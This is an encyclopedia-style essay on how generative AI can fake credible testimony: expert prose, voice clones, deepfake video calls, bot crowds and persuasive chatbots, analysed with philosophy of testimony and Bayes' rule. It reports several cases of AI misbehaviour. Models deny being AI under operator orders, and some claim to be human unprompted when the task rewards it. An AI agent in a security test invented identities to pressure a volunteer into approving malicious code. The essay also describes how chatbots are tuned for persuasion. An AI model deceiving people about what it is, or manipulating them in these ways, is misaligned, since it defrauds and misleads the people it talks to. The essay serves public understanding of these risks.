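# Manipulative use of generative AI to exploit trust in testimony

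## Testimony, trust and calibrated belief

In philosophy, testimony is telling someone that something is so, in speech, writing or a recording, as a reason for them to believe it. Generative AI is software that produces text, speech, images or video on request. People can use it to fabricate testimony, such as a medical explanation that no doctor gave, an imitation of a relative's voice on the phone, or reviews from a hundred invented customers. Such use is manipulative when it exploits the ordinary and mostly sensible trust that people place in what others tell them.

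A large language model (LLM), the kind of system that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast body of text how to continue whatever text a user supplies. Developers then adjust how the model behaves through post-training, in which they reward some kinds of answer over others. This can make the model more helpful, more cautious or more persuasive.

Persuasion is changing a person's attitudes, beliefs or actions through communication. Rational persuasion does this by giving reasons the person can inspect. Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, either through false statements or through misleading true ones. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition.

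### How much people know from others

Most people know their date of birth from their parents and from a certificate that someone else filled in. They also rely on others to know that Antarctica exists, that a blood test came back normal and that the next train leaves from platform 3. The philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* (1748) that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from the reports of others. The encyclopedia article *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) reports that most philosophers think testimony is perhaps the only route to the depth and breadth of knowledge people credit themselves with. Philosophers disagree about how and when it gives knowledge.

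Philosophers also disagree about what counts as testimony. C. A. J. Coady proposed a strict definition in 1992, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out. On his definition, a speaker testifies only if the statement is evidence and the speaker offers it as evidence, the speaker has the relevant competence or credentials, and the statement bears on an open question for people who need evidence about it. Critics reply that someone with a hopeless record on a subject can still testify about it, even though their statement is not evidence. This broader usage suits the study of misplaced trust, which has to include quacks and liars. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes what a speaker means to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes a message to convey. That distinction helps with chatbots. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias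 testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, deny that a machine can testify in the full sense but grant that audiences may treat its statements as testimony.

### When a hearer may believe

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, compares two cases. In one, a friend with a long record of truthfulness mentions that the main road is closed. In the other, the same news comes from a new neighbour about whom the hearer knows nothing. In both cases the road is closed and the hearer believes it. Nearly everyone grants that the belief is reasonable when it comes from the friend, but theories disagree about the neighbour.

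Reductionism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, holds that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and the hearer has no undefeated "defeater", meaning a standing reason to think the statement false or unlikely. The view goes back to Hume, who held that assurance in testimony comes only from having observed that facts usually conform to reports. Some reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. That demand is circular, because checking Alice's word usually means relying on Bill's, and checking Bill's means relying on Carly's. Others make only a local demand, for evidence about this speaker on this occasion. In the version Elizabeth Fricker defends, the hearer looks for the best explanation of why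 the speaker said what she said, and believes her if that explanation is that she is sincere and competent.

The local demand avoids the circularity but may still be too strict. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without evidence that their parents are reliable, and a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to follow them. Tim Kenyon replies, in defence of reductionism, that the traveller knows more than it appears, because the setting indicates how likely an honest answer is.

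Anti-reductionism holds that a hearer needs no positive reasons to be justified in believing what a speaker says, so long as the hearer has no undefeated defeater. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, held that humans are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe what others say. He argued against Hume that if credulity came from reasoning and experience, it should grow as they do, but Reid thought it was strongest in small children (quoted in the teaching page *T. Reid's argument*). Coady added that words could hardly have acquired stable shared meanings unless speakers mostly used them to say true things.

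The standing objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. A reader has no reason to doubt an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, but also no reason to believe them, so accepting the blogger's word seems careless. In a stranger example from Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, that reports tigers eating the aliens' friends. The finder has no defeater because they don't know how reliable aliens are or whether the marks mean what they seem to mean, but believing the report would still be odd.

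On the assurance view, a hearer is justified in believing a statement at least in part because the speaker has taken responsibility for it by giving an assurance that it is true. This assurance is a different kind of reason from evidence. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), describes telling as explicitly assuming responsibility for the truth of the statement. Peter Graham gives an example in his review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A guest who watches the host walk to the fridge for another beer has evidence that there is beer in it. A guest whom the host tells "there's beer in the fridge" also has someone to blame if there is none.

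Moran's main argument is that evidence loses its force when someone has planted it. A detective discounts a cigarette butt in an ashtray after learning that somebody left it there to be found. Speakers always intend their words to be heard, so if words worked as evidence, they would always be suspect. Graham replies, rightly, it seems, that deliberately producing evidence discredits it only when the producer wants to mislead, and that many people produce evidence to help others. The speaker's assurance is also not enough by itself. In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt reads Moran as holding a two-tier theory in which the assurance supplies a reason to believe, but the reason is good only if the speaker is sincere and formed the belief responsibly.

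A strict reductionist would have the hearer check with someone else before believing a neighbour, while an anti-reductionist would let the hearer believe the neighbour without checking. For Moran, the neighbour's word is as good as the neighbour's honesty and care. A skilled impostor causes trouble for all three views. Fake credentials look like the positive reasons the reductionist requires, a smooth performance gives the anti-reductionist no ground for doubt, and an assurance from a person who does not exist leaves the hearer with nobody to hold responsible.

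### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They treat vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, but compatible with trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians move among strangers without fear while keeping a low, mostly unconscious watch for people who are absent-minded or aggressive. Pedestrians can trust each other largely because everybody is watching.

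Older research seemed to show the opposite, as if the mind accepts every claim first and rejects false ones afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When participants were distracted during the signal, they tended later to remember the false sentences as true. But the meanings of these words didn't matter to the participants. Sperber and colleagues point to a later experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov with sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", in which automatic acceptance disappeared. Together, the two results suggest that people make the effort to check a claim only when it matters whether the claim is true.

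A hearer can check a claim's content or its source. She checks content against what she already believes. If she thinks Gil is a doctor and Lucy says he is 22, she has to reject Lucy's claim or revise her own belief. On an unfamiliar subject she may have no relevant beliefs to compare with the claim, so she has to judge the source. A speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons, so that the hearer accepts the conclusion because it follows from them. But the reasons usually depend on testimony too. In one of the examples in *Epistemic Vigilance*, Barbara tries to convince Andy that their friend Steve has a girlfriend by mentioning that Steve keeps visiting New York. Andy can judge the inference for himself, but unless he has noticed the visits, he has only Barbara's word for them.

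Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, argues that a tradition running from ancient Greece to modern social psychology has greatly overstated human gullibility. His main argument is evolutionary. If hearers believed everything, speakers whose interests differed from theirs would exploit them, and hearers would do better to stop listening. People have gone on listening, so they must be filtering what they hear well enough to benefit from communication on average. This argument is about averages, and it is most convincing for face-to-face talk about matters people know. Sperber and colleagues describe the same vigilance as "short-sighted" when it is applied to ideas that spread through whole populations, often with no traceable origin.

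What hearers go by are credibility cues, observable signs from which they infer that a source is competent or honest, together with signs that several sources are independent of one another. Hume's essay, the work of Sperber and colleagues and the New York Journal of Books' review of *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier's book for general readers, yield between them a list like this:

- For competence, hearers look at a source's record on the topic, at whether the source saw the thing at first hand, and at degrees, licences and titles, which more qualified experts award. Expert vocabulary and a fluent explanation serve as quick substitutes.
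- For honesty, they look at goodwill, reputation, whether the source's interests match their own, and what the source stands to lose if caught. They also go by manner: Hume noted that both hesitation and overly violent insistence arouse suspicion.
- For independence, they look at how many sources agree and whether each came to the view separately. Small differences between accounts can help here, since copied stories tend to match too well.

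Some of these cues are much better than others, and a speaker's manner is among the worst. In studies of lie detection, people do badly at spotting lies from behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old. People still judge trustworthiness from faces. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, judgements of trustworthiness made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgements made with no time limit. The speed and consistency of these judgements don't show that they are accurate.

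### What a cue is worth

Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising a belief on new evidence, says how far a cue should move a hearer. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the cue arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the cue if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

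Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five people who claim to be doctors on a health forum is a doctor, so the prior odds that a given claimant is a doctor are 1 to 4. Suppose also that 90% of the doctors and 10% of the impostors write in correct clinical vocabulary. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, so correct vocabulary raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. If the impostors then start using a program that writes like a clinician, and 90% of them now use correct vocabulary too, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The odds stay at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, but a reader who has not noticed the change will still put the probability at 69%.

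Hume's maxim about miracles fits the same formula. He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. An extraordinary claim starts from very low prior odds, so even good testimony may not make it probable. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, for example, a likelihood ratio of 50 still leaves the probability below 5%.

The formula also shows why independence matters. When witnesses reach their views separately, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three witnesses with a ratio of 4 each give a combined ratio of 64. If two of them only repeat the third, the combined ratio is still 4, and a hearer who treats all three as independent overestimates the strength of the evidence by a factor of 16.

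A cue usually has a likelihood ratio above 1 because a dishonest source finds it harder to produce. A source will display a cue when the gain from being believed outweighs the effort of displaying it. Doctors learn clinical vocabulary as part of their training, so using it takes them no extra effort, while an impostor without help would have to study for months. As long as the gain is enough to justify the doctor's effort but not the impostor's, mostly doctors will display the cue. Once the impostor's effort falls enough to be worthwhile, both will display it, and the cue will no longer distinguish them. The cue is therefore informative because of the difference in effort. If honest and dishonest sources have the same amount to gain, a display that takes them equal effort carries no information, however great that effort is. A family password is an excellent cue even though the family can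 give it effortlessly, because an outsider would find it hard to obtain.

Penalties also affect how much reason a hearer has to believe a speaker. Under the right of complaint that Moran describes, a speaker whom others can find and blame risks a penalty for giving a false assurance, so the hearer has some reason to think the speaker can back up what they say. Moran accepts that bystanders have this reason too. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the point with speed limits, which only the police can enforce, though every driver can rely on the police to do so. A speaker with an invented name does not face this penalty.

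### Calibration and discrimination

A hearer can trust too much or too little overall, or trust the wrong claims. A hearer's beliefs are calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the claims they believe with 80% confidence turn out true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims more credence than false ones, whatever the hearer's general level of trust.

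In the invented example below, four people judge the same 100 claims, of which 60 are true. Half the claims come from a good source and half from a poor one.

| Hearer | Confidence in the good source's claims (45 of 50 true) | Confidence in the poor source's claims (15 of 50 true) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Ben | 90% | 30% | Yes | Yes |
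| Cleo | 99% | 60% | No, too trusting | Yes |
| Dov | 50% | 10% | No, too distrustful | Yes |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless as a guide, because she cannot tell the two sources apart. Cleo and Dov sort the claims just as Ben does but assign them the wrong probabilities. A warning that made Cleo as suspicious as Dov would stop her from believing too many falsehoods, but she would then doubt many true claims and be no better at telling true from false. Counterfeit cues threaten discrimination more directly, because if the poor source comes to look exactly like the good one, even Ben can do no better than Ana.

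People who are suspicious in general may not be better judges of others. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, cites experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at working out whom to trust. One explanation is practice, since only people who trust others find out how often that trust was misplaced. The link could also run the other way, because good judges of character can trust more people at less risk.

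## Imitating a credible source: text, voices, identities and crowds

Generative AI removes much of the extra effort that impostors once needed to display a credibility cue, at least when the cue consists of words, sound or images. A language model will produce the vocabulary and style of argument of doctors, lawyers and engineers for people who know no medicine, law or engineering. It also reduces the effort needed for each new message. A quack who has spent months learning to talk like a cardiologist still has to deceive patients one at a time, and still can't pass for an immigration lawyer. With a chatbot, the same person could imitate both professions and deceive many people at once.

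Some cues to a source's credibility remain more reliable because they depend on something outside the message. A program can write "I am a registered nurse", but writing it does not add a name to the nursing register. Generative AI most reduces the reliability of cues that a hearer takes straight from the message without looking anything up.

### Expert style and citations

Specialists are mostly poor at recognising AI imitations of work in their own field. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of studies in which people tried to tell AI content from human work, includes several tests on professionals. In one, 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read answers to mental-health questions from a newspaper and could not tell the experts' answers from the AI's. In another, 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German academic theses and recognised 57%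 of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. A lecturer's verdict of "human" was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for a human text as for an AI one (64% against 43%), which is hardly enough to act on. Tests on eight spine surgeons and seven university instructors had similar results, though the samples were too small to show much.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news articles written by humans and by six language models. Participants could not reliably tell which were which, even when the model was small enough to run on a good laptop. People who reported expertise in the subject judged more accurately, and everyone's accuracy fell after about 30 articles.

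Readers seem better at judging whether an article is true than whether AI wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised true AI-written articles as machine-made only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and fake ones 58.6% of the time. They correctly judged whether the content was true for 65.8% of the true AI articles and 75.1% of the fake ones. So their knowledge of the world still gave them some protection when style no longer did. That protection is weakest on unfamiliar subjects. The paper also raises the possibility that an operator could use truthful AI text to build a source's reputation before introducing fabrications.

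According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people who use language models every day for writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the wording that gave it away. Short training helps other people far less. In an experiment with the early model GPT-3, it raised accuracy only to about 55%. Even perfect detection of AI prose would not reliably identify quacks, because honest doctors use the same tools to write.

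Citations should be a stronger cue than style, since any reader can look them up and a writer who invents one risks exposure, but they protect only readers who check them. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions, with invented quotations. One of them had obtained the decisions from ChatGPT and had asked it whether a case was real, and it said yes. Nobody meant to deceive him, but the citations looked enough like the thousands of real ones he had read to convince him. The airline's lawyers exposed the error when they searched for the cases and could not find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

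### First-person experience

People also give weight to claims of first-hand experience, such as "I went through this myself." Personal detail can also make a text seem human-written. *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman, examined this impression using language models that predate ChatGPT. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judged whether a human or an AI had written self-descriptions of the kind people post on professional, hospitality and dating sites. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that they were right 50% to 52% of the time.

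The participants relied on shared rules of thumb that were wrong. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. They did the same with contractions and mentions of family, but models trained on human writing routinely produce all of these. When Jakesch and his colleagues selected AI profiles with more of these features, participants judged them human more often than they did profiles written by people. Shared mistakes are worse than random errors because anyone who learns the rules behind them can exploit them.

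From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested invented experience outside the laboratory by secretly posting comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. According to the forum's moderators, the identities the accounts adopted included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments.

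The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports the experiment, which randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's style. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the analysis covers the 478 that were not later deleted.

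| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, in the forum's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The generic comments did better than 98% of individual users with at least 30 comments, so the low human average does not explain the gap. The size of the effect is still uncertain, partly because more than half the posts were deleted and excluded, and posters may have been more likely to delete a discussion depending on how it went. A delta also shows only that someone said they had reconsidered, which is less than a lasting change of belief. Most important for trust, none of the three conditions varied whether an account claimed a personal history, so the experiment cannot separate the persuasive effect of the invented rape victim or counsellor from that of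 good arguments.

According to the abstract, no user ever voiced suspicion that an AI had written the comments. This fits the laboratory results on detection, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the forum's rules forbid users from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith.

When the moderators told their users about the experiment in April 2025, the main objection was that people had been made subjects without their consent. In the personalised condition, the team had also profiled posters from their posting history. Reddit called the work an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). In its defence, the team could cite approval from the university's ethics committee, a researcher's review of every comment before posting, and a plan to disclose the experiment afterwards. The university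 stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers then dropped the study.

Concealing the AI can be defended, since people who know they are talking to a persuasive machine will behave differently. But that doesn't justify having the machine claim to be a rape victim, especially in a design that could not measure what the claim contributed.

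### Finding out whether anyone is there

Someone who cannot judge an account from its posts can chat with it, which should reveal more. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested this with a version of the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that 284 people played eight five-minute rounds in which an interrogator chatted with a human and an AI side by side, then chose which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, interrogators chose it over the real human in 73% of its games, according to the survey of earlier work in *Who are you?* by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026). The same paper reports a larger test in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with a partner for two minutes. Players whose partner was a bot recognised it 60% of the time.

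*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether judges could detect a machine in Finnish, a smaller language in which detection might be expected to be easier. The registered prediction was that judges would beat chance. In 36 games, they made 17 correct final judgements and 16 wrong ones, and remained undecided in three.

The hearer can also ask whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave 784 people from 49 countries situations such as a customer-service chat, a possible scam or a dating match, and asked what they would say to find out. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions. People were less likely to ask directly in the dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match.

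AISI then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. The instructions gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, but did not mention disclosure. The text models stated plainly that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Evasive answers counted as failures to disclose, so a low score does not mean that a model usually claimed to be human. The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. Models also disclosed less often in scenarios built around deception, where the hearer most needs to know.

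These rates fell sharply when the instructions included the sentence "Never say you are AI". Among the six models that had disclosed most readily, the rate dropped to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate, which was close to 90% when it had no role to play, fell below 5%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Wynne found in *Is This a Bot?* that eight flagship models all concealed that they were AI when an operator told them to, and that seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when the task rewarded it.

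When someone asks whether they are talking to an AI, a plain "yes, I'm an AI" nearly settles the question, since few people would say it. A denial or a dodge is almost no evidence of a human if the operator may have ordered the model to conceal what it is. If a human never claims to be an AI, and a model under such orders fails to admit it 73% to 97% of the time, a denial or dodge gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.37 in favour of a human.

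### A known voice or face

Recognising a particular person is different from recognising that a speaker is human. A stranger who phones someone in their daughter's voice exploits the trust she has earned over her lifetime.

In a hypothetical case, a man gets an urgent call from a relative who needs money at once. Most calls of this kind are fraudulent, so he puts the prior odds that this one is genuine at 1 to 20. The voice sounds familiar. Before voice cloning, a genuine relative would have sounded familiar 90% of the time, allowing for bad lines and crying, and an impostor 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio was 0.9/0.01, or 90, which raises the odds to 90 to 20, a probability of 82%. If impostors can clone the voice and sound familiar 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the odds become 1.5 to 20, a probability of 7%. If the man still uses the old ratio, he overestimates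 the probability that the call is genuine by 75 percentage points.

Nothing he did would have been foolish a few years earlier. The cue loses most of its value even if only some impostors adopt the technique. If one in ten clones the voice and the rest rely on luck, an impostor sounds familiar 6.9% of the time, the ratio is about 13, and the call has a 39% chance of being genuine.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) provides measurements that can replace some of these invented numbers. In the study, 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings featuring the voices of 100 public figures. They made 124,876 judgements of whether the two voices in a pair belonged to the same person.

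| Second recording in the pair | Judgements of "same speaker" |
|---|---|
| The same speaker, on another occasion | 69% |
| An AI clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker | 26% |
| An AI clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Listeners judged 69% of genuine recordings to be the same speaker, compared with 26% of recordings of an ordinary impostor and 59% of clones. A judgement of "same speaker" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 against an ordinary impostor and about 1.2 against a clone. The first ratio is far below the 90 in the example because, in 78% of the judgements, the listener did not identify the speaker, and people match unfamiliar voices badly. Listeners heard 41% of the clones as somebody else, but this offers little reassurance because they also heard 31% of the genuine recordings as somebody else.

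A relative's voice is harder to imitate convincingly than a celebrity's, because the listener remembers it in detail. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) gave fictional characters the cloned voices of people the participants knew. Participants often recognised the speaker, but they also compared the clone with the person they remembered. The paper cites evidence that listeners can recognise whose voice was cloned even when they are only modestly better than chance at detecting that it is synthetic. An earlier experiment cited in *RealityTest* found 60% correct detection for AI speech in general. No one seems to have measured how often parents believe a clone of their child's voice in a frightening call, so the 60% success rate in the example is an assumption.

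Imitating an acquaintance in writing is harder in some ways, because the impostor needs the person's habits and history as well as a sound. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate one of their team in text chats, using ten years of that researcher's private messages. The interrogators were the researcher's friends or colleagues. In 10 rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, and interrogators chose the system 7 times. In 20 rounds, it competed with the researcher, whom interrogators correctly picked 13 times. Neither result differs statistically from chance, but samples this small would miss a moderate ability to spot the fake. The rules also banned questions such as what someone gave a friend for a birthday, which would be an obvious way to check in ordinary life.

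The best-known fraud of this kind combined fake faces with fake voices. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected a scam, but was reassured by a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to take part, looking and sounding like themselves. The Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call had been a fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

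The employee's first judgement was right, but they overruled it because of cues that had always been reliable enough to justify doing so. Each familiar colleague on the screen also looked like another witness who would have objected if something were wrong, but a single gang had produced them all. One case does not show how often such frauds succeed. Impostors can also invent people instead of imitating real ones. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies.

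### Agreement among many speakers

The fake colleagues at Arup counterfeited independence. The same trick works with strangers, and the arithmetic is more dramatic because independent likelihood ratios multiply.

Suppose ten accounts say that a restaurant gave them food poisoning, and a reader gives each report a modest likelihood ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, their combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they amount to a single report, and the ratio is 2 to 1. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 10 would reach a probability of 99% in the first case and 17% in the second. Even 17% may be too high, because an operator who would have posted the same stories about a clean kitchen has provided no evidence.

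Even slight doubt that accounts are independent should remove most of the effect of their agreement. Suppose each honest account has a 60% chance of reporting poisoning if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Ten independent honest accounts would seldom all agree, whereas ten accounts under one operator always would. If the ten are known to be independent and honest, their all reporting poisoning is 1,024 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reader sees a 1% chance that a single operator is behind them, and treats that operator as one source of the same quality, that ratio falls to about 4. A cautious reader therefore has to discount real crowds as well as fake ones.

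A language model can generate a crowd whose comments differ from one another. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to distinguish real online group discussions from ones that a language model had simulated. They were less accurate when the simulations came from Llama 3 70B, a model that anyone can download, than when they came from GPT-4o. Longer conversations were not significantly easier to identify.

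*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of automated accounts posted near-identical messages, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly for it to be a coincidence. A swarm with varied slang, opinions and posting times would be harder to catch.

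The most direct harm feared from AI-run personas is "synthetic consensus". Personas in many separate communities would voice the same view in each community's own idiom and like one another's posts, so that people who distrust each other would seem to have reached the same conclusion. Citizens often adjust their opinions to what their peers appear to think. They would treat the agreement as independent evidence and pass it on, adding real voices to the false ones. The averaged judgement of a crowd can beat an expert's, but only if its members judge separately.

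Much of this is forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as "conditional claims" which depend on how platforms rank content and earn money. What they report as already observed is more limited:

- Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
- Fabricated news outlets are in operation.
- The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers' programs will collect them as training text.

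None of these is a swarm in the article's sense. The Zurich experiment comes closer because its accounts kept up human identities for months, but it did not test whether several personas who agree are more persuasive than one.

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run false accounts, posted heavily on Twitter about the American election. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this to show the limits of relying on human labour, which AI could remove. It could equally mean that strangers' accounts reach and influence few people however many there are, in which case cheaper accounts would add less than they fear. They also acknowledge that people may retreat to smaller groups and verified news outlets, which would reduce the effect. Their claim about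 lost independence is stronger, because people who mistake one source for many necessarily overestimate how many independent sources they have.

According to Scientific American, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test at AISI in the summer of 2026 created fake online identities to press a volunteer into approving malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer rejected the code.

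## How AI changes minds in conversation

An impostor who passes for a credible source still has to persuade their audience. The Zurich team's AI comments persuaded people on Reddit, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented identities. Researchers can see the effect of a conversation more clearly when they control the model's instructions and measure people's opinions before and after.

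### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK, and published them in *Science* in December 2025. Other studies of AI persuasion use much the same procedure:

1. Participants, whom the researchers recruit and pay through an online survey site, rate their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100.
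2. A computer randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group chats with a model that has instructions to win them over to a particular position. In the *Science* experiments, participants had to stay for at least two rounds of messages and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven rounds, or nine minutes.
4. The control group has no persuasive conversation. In some studies its members chat with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling.
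5. Everyone rates the same statements again, and the researchers compare the two groups' averages.

The control group matters because ratings can drift without any persuasion. Suppose the average rating starts at 45 in both groups, then rises to 57 in the treatment group and 47 in the control group. The conversation's effect is 10 points, because 2 points of the treatment group's 12-point rise would have happened anyway.

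A 10-point effect is an average, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or one person in five could have moved by 50 while the others did not move. Some of the movement may also come from people who already agreed and went from 80 to 90.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 issues balanced between left and right. To find out whether conversation itself makes a model more persuasive, they had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of chatting with it. The messages moved opinion by roughly 6 to 7 points. Conversation added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, which the paper reports as gains of 41% and 52%. Some of that gain may come from the amount of text, since a nine-minute chat can include far more than 200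 words.

By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in a smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A small study can easily miss a difference of three points.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The pattern was clearest among models the researchers had post-trained identically, and it disappeared among commercial models, which developers post-train in different ways. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing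 power would add.

OpenAI had not announced that update as training in persuasion, so the team also tried to train for persuasion deliberately. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a separate model that predicts how far a reply will shift the hearer's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. For open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It raised one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a chatbot as persuasive as a recent commercial one. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that picking the best one made little difference. Training models to copy 9,000 of the most persuasive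 conversations brought no detectable gain.

The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the reward model did. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven others based on theories of persuasion. The best was to supply facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27%. Two techniques that political campaigners regard highly did worse than the basic instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Tailoring arguments to personal information added less than half a point.

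Conversations that combined the most persuasive conditions moved opinion by 15.9 points overall, compared with 9.4 points in the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, these conversations moved opinion by 26.1 points.

### AI against human persuaders

People seem to be about as persuasive as AI models released up to early 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI directly with human communicators. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is half a point on a 100-point opinion scale if the standard deviation is 25.

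The studies' results varied more than chance would explain. In seven of the twelve comparisons, participants read a single message, and in five of those the message came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hölbling and colleagues analysed format, model and subject together and found that conversations did better than single messages, but they estimated six quantities from twelve results, so the pattern could easily be noise.

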